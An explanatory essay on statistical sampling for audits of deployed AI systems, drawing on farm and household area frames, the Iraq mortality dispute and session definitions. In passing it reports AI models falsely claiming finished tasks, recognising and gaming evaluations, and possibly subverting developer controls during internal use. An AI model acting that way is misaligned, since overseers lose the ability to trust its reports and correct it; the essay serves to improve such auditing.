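# Sampling deployed AI behaviour without a list of interactions: area frames, accounts, sessions and regions

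## What an audit of deployed AI estimates, and why there may be no list to sample from

An audit of a deployed AI system measures how the system behaves for the people who use it. Usually the auditor wants to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. A regulator may want to know what share of a chatbot's replies last week contained dangerous medical advice. A company's safety team may want to know how often its model told users that it had finished a task when it had not. Nobody can read every reply of a system with millions of users, so the auditor reads a sample and uses it to estimate the frequency across all replies.

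Pollsters prefer to sample at random from a list of every member of the population, because they can then calculate the likely size of the error. For AI systems, a list of interactions often doesn't exist or isn't available to the auditor. Survey statisticians had the same problem with farms, and got around it by sampling areas of a map and counting what was inside them. Auditors might similarly sample accounts, sessions, regions or periods of time, and examine the interactions in each.

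### Why written tests leave the question open

Developers mostly evaluate a model before release, on prompts that researchers wrote. This gives a failure rate on those prompts. To convert it to a weekly rate in use, an auditor has to know how often users send each kind of prompt. Suppose a model fails on 20% of messages about self-harm and 0.1% of all others. Its failure rate is about 10% on a test set split evenly between the two, but about 0.3% in use if messages about self-harm make up 1% of traffic.

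The mix of uses is hard to guess and changes over time. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that teachers planning lessons and software developers use the same model very differently, and that users change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs. Some failures also appear only in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that staff tried internally on a limited scale. They saw failures that existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. In the same post, OpenAI argues that a useful evaluation should match the distribution and length of tasks in real deployment, which requires someone to measure those tasks first.

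The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of testing only the finished model. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars as a warning of how far a manufacturer can engineer a test result.

### One day of use, counted five ways

The basic unit of the audit is the interaction, which is one user message and the model's reply. A conversation is a thread of interactions that share one context. A session is a run of activity by one account that ends after a set period of inactivity, such as thirty minutes. An account, which is not the same as a person, is a login or other identifier under which the provider records interactions.

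Suppose a teacher named Marta asks a chatbot three questions about a soup recipe before work, then two about train times in a new thread. At noon she signs in with her school's account and sends four messages about a lesson plan. In the evening she returns to the recipe thread on her own account and asks one more question. Ten minutes later her son uses the same login to ask two questions about his homework in a new thread. That makes twelve interactions, four conversations, three sessions, two accounts and two people.

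Each interaction belongs to one unit of each larger type, but those units do not nest neatly inside one another. For example, the recipe thread runs across two sessions, the evening session contains two conversations by two people, and Marta has two accounts, one of which she shares.

### Populations, frames and weights

The target population is all the units the audit is about, for instance every interaction with a given model between Monday and Sunday. Someone has to decide whether it includes automated requests and the company's own test traffic. Vadlamani and colleagues raise a harder case, an audit that covers only reasonable use of the model, where the auditor must first define "reasonable".

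The estimand is the exact quantity that an estimate is meant to measure. If one of the twelve replies on Marta's two accounts was harmful, the failure rate is one in twelve by interaction and one in two by account. Both rates are correct, and disputes over audits can come down to this kind of difference, with each side drawing a different conclusion from the same data. Vadlamani and colleagues retell the case of COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that US defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates across racial groups and found bias against Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups.

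A sampling frame is the list, map or procedure that the auditor uses to reach the population and draw the sample. A list frame names every unit. An area frame consists of pieces of territory that together cover the population, and the surveyor counts units only inside the pieces drawn. A cluster is a group of interactions that enter the sample together, such as everything one account did in a week. A stratum is a group from which the auditor always draws some units. For example, the auditor might always sample both free and paying users, so that differences between the two groups add no sampling error.

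Each unit has an inclusion probability *π*, the chance that it enters the sample under the design. In the estimate, each sampled unit counts as 1/*π* units. If *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of failures is the sum of *y*/*π* over the sample. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

Three interactions are enough to see it work. An auditor samples general traffic at 1 in 1,000 and medical questions, which worry her more, at 1 in 100. She ends up with two general interactions, both fine, and one medical interaction, which is a failure. The general ones count for 1,000 each and the medical one for 100. Her estimate is 100 failures among 2,100 interactions, or 4.8%. Without the weights she would have reported one in three. (Three is of course far too few to trust.)

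A unit with a 1/1,000 probability of selection appears, on average, in one of every thousand possible samples. It gets a weight of 1,000 when it appears, so it counts once on average over all possible samples. A unit with no chance of selection never counts, and reweighting the other units can't make up for its absence unless we assume that they resemble it.

The rule requires each interaction's probability of selection, which an auditor can know without listing the interactions. Area frames depend on this. If an auditor draws one account in a thousand at random and reads everything under it, each interaction has a 1/1,000 probability of selection, provided it belongs to exactly one account. If she reads only a random tenth of the interactions under each account she draws, the probability falls to 1/10,000.

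### Why interactions go unlisted

A provider's records are the obvious candidate for a list, but how much they hold depends on what the provider keeps and for how long. The terms below are those in force in the second half of 2026. For OpenAI, they come from *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and the published data controls for its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. For Anthropic's Claude models, they come from *How long do you store my data?*, *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Covered Models*. Both companies reserve exceptions for legal duties and investigations of misuse.

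| Traffic | How long the provider keeps the content | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| Claude consumer plans, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Anthropic |
| Claude consumer plans, user allows training | De-identified copy for up to 5 years | Anthropic |
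| Claude chats that automated systems flag as violations | Up to 2 years | Anthropic |
| OpenAI API, default abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | No prompts or replies, with narrow exceptions | OpenAI |
| Anthropic API, default | Up to 30 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's most capable models, business customers | At least 30 days, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers | Anthropic |

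For much of this traffic, the list lasts about a month. An auditor who asks in December about a week in September will find only the records that were kept, which are not a random sample. Suppose users delete 10,000 Claude chats, 100 of which the automated systems had flagged. Two months later, those 100 may be all that remain. The flags mark violations of the usage policy, not the model's mistakes as such, but the two probably occur together often enough to seriously bias an estimate of the failure rate.

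De-identified copies last longer, but they are no longer linked to accounts, so the auditor cannot sample accounts and then read the conversations in each. An archive kept for training also leaves out temporary chats and everyone who opted out of training. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company does not use temporary chats to improve its models unless the user saves them.

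Business traffic is the larger gap, and throughout the summer of 2026 providers argued with their customers about retaining it. From 9 June Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models because, it said, some misuse shows only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) supported the opposite policy in August. It previewed a system in which automated checks run across related interactions and the company receives only a limited signal about the type of risk. Under this system, OpenAI staff cannot read the content even after a flag. By September Anthropic had decided to replace its rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the rule had kept banks, hospitals and law firms from adopting the models, and that its replacement will keep monitoring data in cloud storage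 that the customer controls.

A provider may well know how many of these requests a client sent without being able to read any of them. OpenAI's terms, for example, treat usage statistics and billing information as separate from customer content. The provider can therefore report what share of traffic it could not examine, which is very useful, but it cannot report the failure rate within that share.

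Someone who chats without logging in may leave a record that can't be linked to an account. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published) on their own computer doesn't have to send the developer anything. How much these gaps distort an estimate depends on what share of interactions is missing and how much those interactions differ from the rest.

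### What each auditor could list

The provider comes closest to having a list. It can enumerate accounts and the conversations it still holds under each, and sample both with known probabilities. But its privacy rules may restrict who can read the sample. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* covers organisations that had to turn on retention to use the newest models. By default, no Anthropic employee can read their stored conversations, and human reviewers can get access only through controlled routes, for example after an automated flag. A random sample for human reading does not fit those rules, so software would have to judge the conversations, and it would make errors of its own.

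The next kind of assessor works inside the provider. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), adds that six METR researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to redact certain categories of information, including customer data. Such redactions might remove the conversations behind a failure rate but leave the rate itself, since it is an aggregate.

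If Anthropic's risk teams can sample stored conversations, METR perhaps could too. METR's assessment published on 5 November, however, was about how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evidence was about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage.

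OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. For estimating a rate, though, the level of access matters less than which records it covers. OpenAI's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), initially focus on models "during training and internal use".

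Within that scope, the assessors do get something like a list. METR may sample rollouts, the recorded attempts of a model at its tasks, from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, selected internal evaluations, and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's work is the closest to deployment. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its six evaluators will spend four months partly on whether models tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. An assessor could draw a probability sample from such records and estimate a failure rate for training runs or for use by OpenAI's own staff, but not for the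 public's conversations with ChatGPT, which are a different population.

Outsiders have no records. Vadlamani and colleagues class researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users as having "black-box" access, meaning they can send inputs and look at the outputs. Outsiders can send as many prompts as their budget allows, but these are their own prompts, so this approach has the same problem as written tests. To learn about other people's interactions, outsiders have to reach those people or find another route that doesn't go through the provider.

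### A term from surveys of land

Vadlamani and colleagues come close to addressing this problem. They want auditors to treat auditing as a statistical task, "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty", and to estimate the risk that a system in use breaks a stated requirement. One method they recommend, Conformal Fairness, checks a model against a held-out audit set. This set must be exchangeable with the calibration data, which means roughly that shuffling the two together would not change their statistical pattern. They don't say where an auditor of a live system should get such a set, and they never mention sampling frames. No published work seems to propose area frames for AI interactions under that name.

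The term "area frame" comes from land surveys, and its use for AI is an analogy that has to be tested. A field stays in one place, and a surveyor can assign it to one segment of the map or use a rule to split it between two. Marta's two accounts, one of which she shares with her son, have no such fixed location or clear boundaries.

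## How area frames work in farm and household surveys

Farms open, merge and close faster than any office can update a list of them, but the land doesn't move. Researchers can therefore find unlisted farms by sampling land. They need rules for deciding which farms belong to which piece of land, and much of the method consists of working out those rules.

### From Iowa to a national survey

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) developed the method with the Statistical Laboratory of Iowa State College, now Iowa State University. Fuller dates their agreement to 1 July 1938 in *The Master Sample of Agriculture*. They later worked with the Bureau of the Census to build the Master Sample of Agriculture, a national sample of small areas. A master sample serves many surveys, which spreads the cost of preparing the maps.

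In 1954 the department began its own research surveys, covering 703 segments in 100 counties across ten states. It added states over the next decade until the survey covered all 48 contiguous ones. The department's statistics agency, the National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS), now calls it the June Area Survey.

The sample has shrunk since. A USDA NASS page online in 2004 reports about 15,400 segments, roughly 0.7% of the land in those 48 states, and interviews with about 52,000 farm operators. An undated USDA NASS handout gives approximately 11,000 segments and nearly 40,000 producers. By 2019 there were about 9,000 segments, according to *Special Topic Session (STS)*, a proceedings volume from that year's world statistics congress. For 2025, USDA NASS's *Supplemental Supporting Statement* lists a planned sample of 35,000 agricultural tracts and 45,000 non-agricultural ones. A tract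 is the part of a segment that one operator runs, so these figures don't convert directly into segments.

### Drawing a sample of land

The frame has to include all the land in a state, farmed or not. Staff divide the land into pieces that do not overlap and leave no gaps. They can lay a regular grid over the map or follow roads, rivers and other lines that an interviewer will recognise on the ground. Cities stay in the frame because some people keep goats there.

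Staff then sort the land into strata by use, for example mostly cropland, mixed farmland, open range and city. This lets them sample cropland heavily and range lightly.

Sampling in stages lets surveyors select segments at random without mapping every segment in the state. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Handbook on Master Sampling Frames for Agricultural Statistics* (2015) describes how surveyors first select larger "counting units" and divide only those into segments. Suppose a stratum has room for 12,000 segments and the budget covers 60. Staff select 60 counting units, giving each a chance proportional to the number of segments it would hold. A unit with room for eight segments has a chance of 60 × 8/12,000, or 4%. If it is selected, staff divide it into eight segments and pick one at random, so each segment has an overall chance of 4% × 1/8, or 0.5%. A unit with room for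 five has a 2.5% chance, and each of its segments then has a one in five chance, which also gives 0.5%. Every segment in the stratum therefore has the same chance of selection, and staff only have to draw segment boundaries within the 60 selected units.

Interviewers then visit each sampled segment. Van Horn's *Supporting Statement* for the yield surveys, which NASS filed in April 2026, describes how they account for all land within the segment, mark the boundary of each tract and work out its acreage. They also record woods, car parks and idle fields, because an interviewer who recorded only the farms she noticed could not tell whether she had missed one.

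Finally, staff multiply what they found in each segment by a weight, which is the inverse of the segment's probability of selection. At a probability of 0.5% the weight is 200, so 9,000 acres of corn in the sampled segments become an estimate of 1.8 million acres in the stratum.

### One farm under three rules

Farm boundaries do not follow segment boundaries. Suppose a 400-acre farm with 150 acres of corn lies across three segments, A, B and C, each with a selection probability of 1/200, and the farmhouse is in A. If the sample includes B but not A or C, the survey needs a rule for how much of the farm's corn to count.

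Survey statisticians use three rules to decide how much of a farm to count in a segment. Under the closed-segment rule, as FAO defines it, they count only what lies inside the segment's boundary. Under the open-segment rule, they count the whole farm if its headquarters, or the farmer's household, lies inside the segment, and none of it otherwise. Under the weighted rule, they assign each segment containing part of the farm a share of the farm's total equal to the share of the farm's land inside that segment.

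| Segment drawn | Farm's land in it (acres) | Corn in it (acres) | Corn counted, closed | Corn counted, open | Corn counted, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (farmhouse) | 100 | 20 | 20 | 150 | 37.5 |
| B | 120 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| C | 180 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 67.5 |
| Total | 400 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

If B enters the sample, the closed rule adds 90 × 200 = 18,000 acres to the estimate, the open rule adds nothing, and the weighted rule adds 9,000. All three are far from the farm's actual 150 acres. But the totals in the bottom row are all 150, so under each rule the farm contributes 150 acres on average over all possible samples.

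Now suppose that interviewers counted the whole farm whenever they found any of its land. The farm would contribute 150 acres through each of A, B and C, for an average of 450. A small farm that fitted inside one segment would still count once, so the survey would give large farms too much weight. A farm's multiplicity is the number of frame units through which surveyors can reach it, which is three here. Surveyors can correct the estimate by dividing each farm's contribution by its multiplicity, provided they can find out the multiplicity of every farm in the sample.

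Each of the proper rules has practical problems. The closed rule suits crops, because farmer and interviewer can go through the fields one by one on an aerial photograph. It works badly for anything that belongs to the farm as a whole, such as wages or grain in storage, since nobody knows what part of the wage bill fell inside segment B. The open rule handles wages easily, but most samples miss the farm, and those that include it count the whole farm 200 times. It also requires a definition of headquarters that works for a company with an office in town.

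The weighted rule spreads the farm more evenly across segments, which usually makes the estimate less variable, but it depends on the farmer knowing how much land he operates in total. If he forgets a rented field and reports 320 acres instead of 400, the share in segment B rises from 30% to 37.5%. Even if he reports his 150 acres of corn correctly, B contributes 56 acres instead of 45, which is 25% too high.

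### Counting households afresh

Household surveys use the same idea, with dwellings in place of fields. The pieces are usually enumeration areas, which are districts that a census office draws small enough for one census-taker to cover. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which many poorer countries use to measure things like child mortality, work this way.

Surveyors draw areas with probability proportional to size, using the number of households at the last census. They then send a team to each drawn area to list every dwelling in it, and select a fixed number of households from the new list. If there are *a* areas to draw, *M* households in the country at the census, *Mᵢ* of them in area *i*, *Nᵢ* on the new list for that area, and *n* households to interview there, each household's inclusion probability is

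*π* = (*a* × *Mᵢ*/*M*) × (*n*/*Nᵢ*).

Suppose a survey in a country of one million households draws 400 areas and interviews 25 households in each. An area with 150 households at the census has a 6% chance of selection. If the new list also has 150 households, each has a one in six chance of selection at the second stage and a 1% chance overall. The area's size cancels out, so every household in the country gets a weight of 100 if the census is still accurate.

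The census count is usually out of date. Suppose a developer has built a block of flats since the census and the team now finds 300 households. Each household's selection probability halves to 0.5% and its weight doubles to 200, so the estimate is less precise but still unbiased. If the team had saved a day's work by selecting from the census list, nobody in the new flats could have entered the sample.

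### Adding a list of large farms

Area samples are poor at measuring things that are rare and concentrated. If 100 of the 20,000 segments in a stratum contain all the hops, in equal amounts, a sample of 100 segments has a 61% chance of containing no hops. It has a 30% chance of containing one segment with hops, which makes the estimate twice the true figure, and an 8% chance of containing two, which makes it four times the true figure. The estimate is right on average over all possible samples, but no single sample puts it close to the true figure.

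A few giant farms cause the same difficulty, but government offices already know about them, so NASS also keeps a list. According to a USDA NASS web page, the agency sampled large farms (for example, Iowa farms with more than 5,000 acres of cropland) at high rates and farms with fewer than 50 acres at very low rates. A list is also cheaper to use. USDA NASS noted that much of the list sample could answer by post or telephone, while area sampling needed in-person interviews.

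The difficulty is that a farm on the list also sits on the map, so it can enter the sample twice. Hartley (1962), in *Multiple Frame Surveys*, gave the general solution. With a complete area frame and a partial list, every farm is either on the map alone or in the overlap, on both. The total is then

farms on the map alone + *p* × overlap as estimated from the area sample + (1 − *p*) × overlap as estimated from the list sample,

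where *p* is a number between 0 and 1. Whatever value the statistician chooses for *p*, each overlap farm counts *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 time on average. The choice affects only precision, and Hartley showed how to choose the value that minimises the variance.

NASS uses the simplest case, *p* = 0, which statisticians call the screening estimator. Van Horn's *Supporting Statement* for the main survey programme explains that staff match each operator they find in the area sample against the names on the list. The list sample already represents the operators who match, so only those who don't are added to the total, each with the area weight. Suppose the list sample gives an estimate of one million acres, and the area sample turns up ten farms, eight of them on the list. If the other two have 50 acres each and a weight of 200, they add 20,000 acres that the list would have missed, and the final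 estimate is 1,020,000 acres.

The estimate now depends on matching farms correctly between the two frames. If the list has Smith Land Holdings and the interviewer writes down Joe Smith, the office may not connect them and will count the farm through both frames. If the office wrongly matches him to a different Joe Smith on the list, his farm drops out of the estimate, along with the 199 others it represented.

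Since 2025 NASS has been changing how it uses both frames. Ridolfo (2021), in *Usability of the 2021 June Area Survey Prescreening Materials*, explained that the area survey had to use personal interviews because the agency didn't know in advance who operated the land in a drawn segment. In March 2025 USDA NASS nevertheless planned to move the survey mainly to post, web and telephone, and to cut the questionnaire to acreage, crops and livestock. Personal interviews meant fewer contacts with each respondent, but they were expensive. Another *Supporting Statement* describes a 2025 Area Screening Survey as a pilot for the new arrangement.

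The list sample, meanwhile, has grown from about 67,700 farm operators in USDA NASS's *Acreage* (2025) to about 90,300 in USDA NASS's *Acreage* (2026). Van Horn attributes the planned increase to respondent fatigue and growing hostility to surveys. Both acreage reports describe the sample as coming from a list that gives every US operation a chance of selection. A list can do that only if it is complete or if another source covers the farms it lacks, and Van Horn describes measuring the list's incompleteness as one purpose of the area frame. The same filing, which USDA NASS (2026) submitted for approval on 17 March, reinstates a larger check for June 2027, the Agricultural Coverage Evaluation Survey. Every five years, this survey adds more area samples to the June survey to correct the agricultural census for farms that it missed or misclassified.

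NASS may rely less on its area frame in future. Van Horn says the list-based June survey could replace the area survey as the source of fields for measuring crop yields, in which case staff would select farms instead of individual tracts. Clayton (2026), in *Turning to Technology, USDA Leaders Want Fewer Surprises in Acreage, Yield Estimates*, reports that USDA officials want simpler questionnaires, more satellite data and perhaps data from farm machinery. Satellite images can be used to measure a field of corn without a survey, but they don't show who farms it or what is in the barn.

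Estimates for concentrated crops can be imprecise even with a big list. In June 2025 the relative standard error, the typical sampling error as a percentage of the estimate, was 1.4% for corn and 11.4% for upland cotton, which covers about a tenth as much land. A year later the cotton figure was 4.0%. Sampling a third more operators would have lowered it only to about 10%, by the usual square-root rule. A different allocation of the sample may account for the rest of the drop, or the 2025 sample may have included a few farms with unusually large acreages and weights.

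### Old maps and missed doors

Frames go out of date because building them takes so much work. The traditional area frame for Oklahoma took 4,552 staff hours, according to *Special Topic Session (STS)*. A newer process, which combines automated results with manual editing, cut this to 1,980 hours, still about a year's work for one person. NASS used this process to build ten state frames from 2014 onwards.

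The effect of an outdated map depends on which part is out of date. If farmers have ploughed land that the frame still classes as open range, the few segments sampled there will have very large weights and a lot of unexpected corn. The estimate will vary more from sample to sample, but it won't be biased. The problem is worse if the road that marked a segment's edge has disappeared, because interviewers have to guess where the segment ends. If they place the boundary too far out, they count land that belongs to the neighbouring segment, and the weight of 200 multiplies the error.

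Listing the dwellings inside a sampled area can also go wrong. To save time, survey organisations often give listers an existing address list to correct instead of having them start from scratch. Eckman and Kreuter (2011), in *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing*, tested this practice by deleting some real dwellings from the lists and adding some that did not exist. Listers tended to trust the lists, failing to restore some of the deleted dwellings and leaving in some of the invented ones. A real dwelling that stays off the list has an inclusion probability of zero, even though its area was sampled.

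Some people won't answer. For the area survey, USDA NASS planned on responses from 28,000 of the 35,000 agricultural tracts, or 80%. The yield surveys need a farmer's permission to enter the field, and Van Horn gives 2025 completion rates of 65% for corn, 69% for soybeans and 72% for wheat. Surveyors know these tracts exist, and often roughly how big they are, so they can adjust for refusals better than for farms they never found, but they still have to assume something about what the farmers who refused would have reported.

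### The dispute over main streets in Iraq

A survey of deaths in Iraq led to a bitter argument about area sampling. In *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq*, published in *The Lancet*, Burnham, Lafta and colleagues (2006) estimated that the war had caused about 655,000 excess deaths (95% confidence interval roughly 393,000 to 943,000), based on interviews with 1,849 households in 47 clusters. They allocated clusters to provinces and then to towns and districts in proportion to population, which is standard, but they had no enumeration areas and made no full list of dwellings. According to the article, the team picked a main street at random, then a residential street crossing it, then a starting house, and went door to door until they had 40 households.

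Johnson, Spagat and colleagues (2008) objected in *Bias in Epidemiological Studies of Conflict Mortality* that homes on streets that didn't cross a main street had no chance of being selected. They argued that car bombs, patrols and checkpoints were more common on main streets, so people living nearby would have died at higher rates and the survey would have overstated deaths across the country.

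They put this into a small model, where the inner zone is the set of homes that the procedure can reach. The model assumes that the risk of violent death in the inner zone is five times the risk outside, that ten people live outside for every one inside, and that everyone spends 15/16 of their time in their own zone and the rest in the other. If the outside risk is 1, an inner resident's risk is 15/16 × 5 + 1/16 × 1 = 4.75, and an outer resident's is 15/16 × 1 + 1/16 × 5 = 1.25. The population average is (4.75 + 10 × 1.25)/11, or about 1.57. A survey that reached only the inner zone would find a violent death rate about three times the true rate.

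The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the ten-to-one ratio, which Johnson and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Under the same model, the overstatement is a factor of about 1.6 if there are equal numbers of people inside and outside, and only 7% if there is one person outside for every ten inside.

The survey's researchers disputed this point. They replied that the article had shortened the description of their method, and that where an area had residential streets that did not cross a main street, the teams had included those streets in the random selection. If the teams did so consistently, few people had no chance of being selected and the bias was small. The researchers could have supported this reply with a record of which streets each team had listed and how it had chosen among them, but they published no such record. In 2009 the American Association for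 Public Opinion Research censured Gilbert Burnham, the survey's lead author, for refusing to disclose basic information about his methods.

A larger survey by Iraq's government and the World Health Organization put violent deaths up to June 2006 at about 151,000, compared with about 601,000 from Burnham and colleagues. The difference doesn't show how large the main-street bias was, because the larger survey could not visit about a tenth of its clusters, which were too dangerous, and its team had to estimate deaths there by other means. Without the streets' selection probabilities, nobody outside Burnham's team can work out whether the bias was large or trivial, and for that reason alone I would put little weight on the team's 2006 estimate.

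### Four conditions

Area sampling works when the four conditions below hold. An auditor who wants to use accounts or sessions instead of land would have to show that the conditions also hold for those units.

1. The pieces cover the entire population, with no gaps and no overlaps.
2. A fixed rule ties each unit to one or more pieces, and the unit's shares across all the pieces add up to one. Surveyors have to be able to apply the rule with what they can learn from the pieces they draw.
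3. Surveyors can count everything in a drawn piece, or list everything in it and sample from that list.
4. Surveyors know the chance of drawing each piece, and of selecting each unit within it, and none of these chances is zero.

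## Whether accounts, sessions, regions or time periods can serve as the map

Of the units an auditor could sample in place of land, randomly drawn minutes come closest to meeting the four conditions for an area frame. Accounts do nearly as well on services that require a login. Regions make poor clusters but good strata. The table compares the candidates for an audit whose basic unit is the interaction.

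| Candidate | 1. Pieces cover everything, without overlap | 2. A fixed rule places each interaction | 3. Auditor can count what is inside | 4. Known chance of selection, never zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Logged-in use only | Yes | While the provider keeps the content | Yes, if the list includes new and closed accounts |
| Sessions | Only where the provider can link requests | Yes, once someone sets an inactivity limit | While the provider keeps the content | Only after someone splits the log into sessions |
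| Regions | Yes, with a category for unknown locations | Yes, by recorded location, which may be wrong | While the provider keeps the content | Yes, if the auditor can reach every region |
| Minutes | Yes | Yes | Only if someone records the whole minute | Yes |
| Households or devices | Households leave out automated use | Difficult, since people share and switch devices | Only if people hand over their logs | Yes for addresses, rarely for devices |

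### Accounts

Each interaction under a login belongs to exactly one account, even if several people share that login, so an auditor who draws accounts at random can estimate the per-interaction rate without knowing who was typing. Any figure about users, however, needs weights that correct for how many accounts each person uses. If Marta has two accounts and shares one with her son, she can enter the sample through either, but he can enter only through the shared one.

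Logged-out use has no account. A provider can partly make up for this with cookies, the small files that a website leaves in a browser. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, identifying them by a combination of logins and cookies. Someone who clears their cookies or changes browser looks like a new user, but each interaction still has one identifier.

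Automated use can spread over thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's replies and train their own models on them. The accounts produced over 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 each. Some of this traffic went through commercial proxy services, which resell access to the model. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' prompts with requests from unrelated customers.

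If an auditor draws one account in a thousand, she can expect about 24 of these accounts and 16,000 of their exchanges. With the usual weights, those exchanges represent 16 million, which is correct if the audit covers all traffic. If it covers only ordinary users, she has to remove these accounts, but she may not be able to recognise them. According to Anthropic, a typical prompt from these campaigns may look harmless by itself, and the pattern becomes clear only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. If she read a handful of the accounts, each would look like it belonged to an ordinary data analyst. She would need the provider to label the accounts and explain how it did so.

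The list of accounts also has to match the period. When a provider bans one of these accounts, another takes its place, so a list from Monday morning lacks accounts that opened on Tuesday, and a list from Sunday night may lack accounts that closed on Thursday. Business surveys have a slower version of this problem. The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Survey Coverage* (1990) describes studies in Florida and New York of the file from which the Bureau of Labor Statistics draws employers. The median new business took 120 days to reach the file. A provider knows about a new account immediately, so an auditor can avoid the delay by asking for every account that was open at any time during the period.

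### Sessions

The number of sessions depends on the inactivity limit the auditor chooses. The table below shows ten messages that one account sends in a day, split into sessions first with a 10-minute limit and then with a 60-minute one.

| Message | Time | Minutes since the previous message | Session, 10-minute limit | Session, 60-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:02 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 08:05 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
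| 3 | 08:31 | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 12:10 | 219 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 12:14 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 12:40 | 26 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 19:00 | 380 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 19:04 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 19:50 | 46 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 20:40 | 50 | 7 | 3 |

The same day contains seven sessions under the shorter limit and three under the longer one. If only the reply to message 3 was a failure, the share of sessions with a failure rises from 14% to 33% with the longer limit, while the failure rate per interaction stays at 10%.

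Researchers who study web traffic disagree about whether there is a right limit. *What's in a Session* (Meiss, Duncan and colleagues, 2010) analysed two months of browsing by 967 users in a student dormitory. A five-minute limit gave an average of 520 sessions per user. The researchers tried many other limits, hoping to find a range where the results stayed stable, but the number, length and size of sessions all changed smoothly with the limit. They concluded that the choice was "purely arbitrary". The gaps between one user's clicks ranged from seconds to days with no typical length, so the data gave no way to distinguish a pause within a session from a pause between sessions.

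Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues (2014) came to the opposite view in *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time*. They analysed several kinds of activity separately, including video games, searches, page views and volunteer contributions, and found regular clusters that supported an inactivity limit of about an hour, rather than the 30 minutes or so that earlier writers had advised. Chat messages are probably more like searches than like the mixed page requests from a dormitory, so an hour is a defensible default, but both studies are older than today's chatbots.

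The choice of limit has little effect on a per-interaction rate, because any fixed limit puts each interaction in exactly one session. But two auditors can compare per-session figures only if they used the same limit. Sessions are also awkward to sample directly, because someone must first split the entire log into sessions. An auditor can avoid this by sampling accounts and splitting only their logs.

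AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running code and using other software, make a session even harder to define. SyFI, a group at the University of Washington, publishes records of work by coding agents. It defines a session as one continuous trace of work, which may include several requests. In SyFI's *TraceLab*, half the sessions contain a single request from the user, but the average is 10.1 and one session in a hundred has 161 or more. The average session includes 92 tool calls, in which the agent runs a command or fetches a file.

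Where an inactivity limit ends a session depends on what counts as activity. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of turns in its coding product Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. A person who waits 45 minutes for the agent to finish appears to have left if the auditor measures gaps between user messages, but the same work is one session if she measures from the end of the agent's reply.

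Software companies often define a session as whatever the user can still resume. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyses 24 hours of records from three deployed agents, one of which had 35,037 coding sessions. The sessions spent far more time idle than running, and users could return to them after long pauses. A session defined this way may last for days if the user leaves it open.

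Many requests also arrive without a session label. *SMetric* (2026), a study of how to schedule requests from a commercial coding agent, had to reconstruct the sessions afterwards because the requests had no session identifier. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests to its public API into sessions, so it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls instead, and acknowledged that this over-represents deployments that make many calls in sequence. A developer may also move between products, and according to *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), common monitoring tools do not by default link someone's work in Claude Code to their work in Cursor, a rival product.

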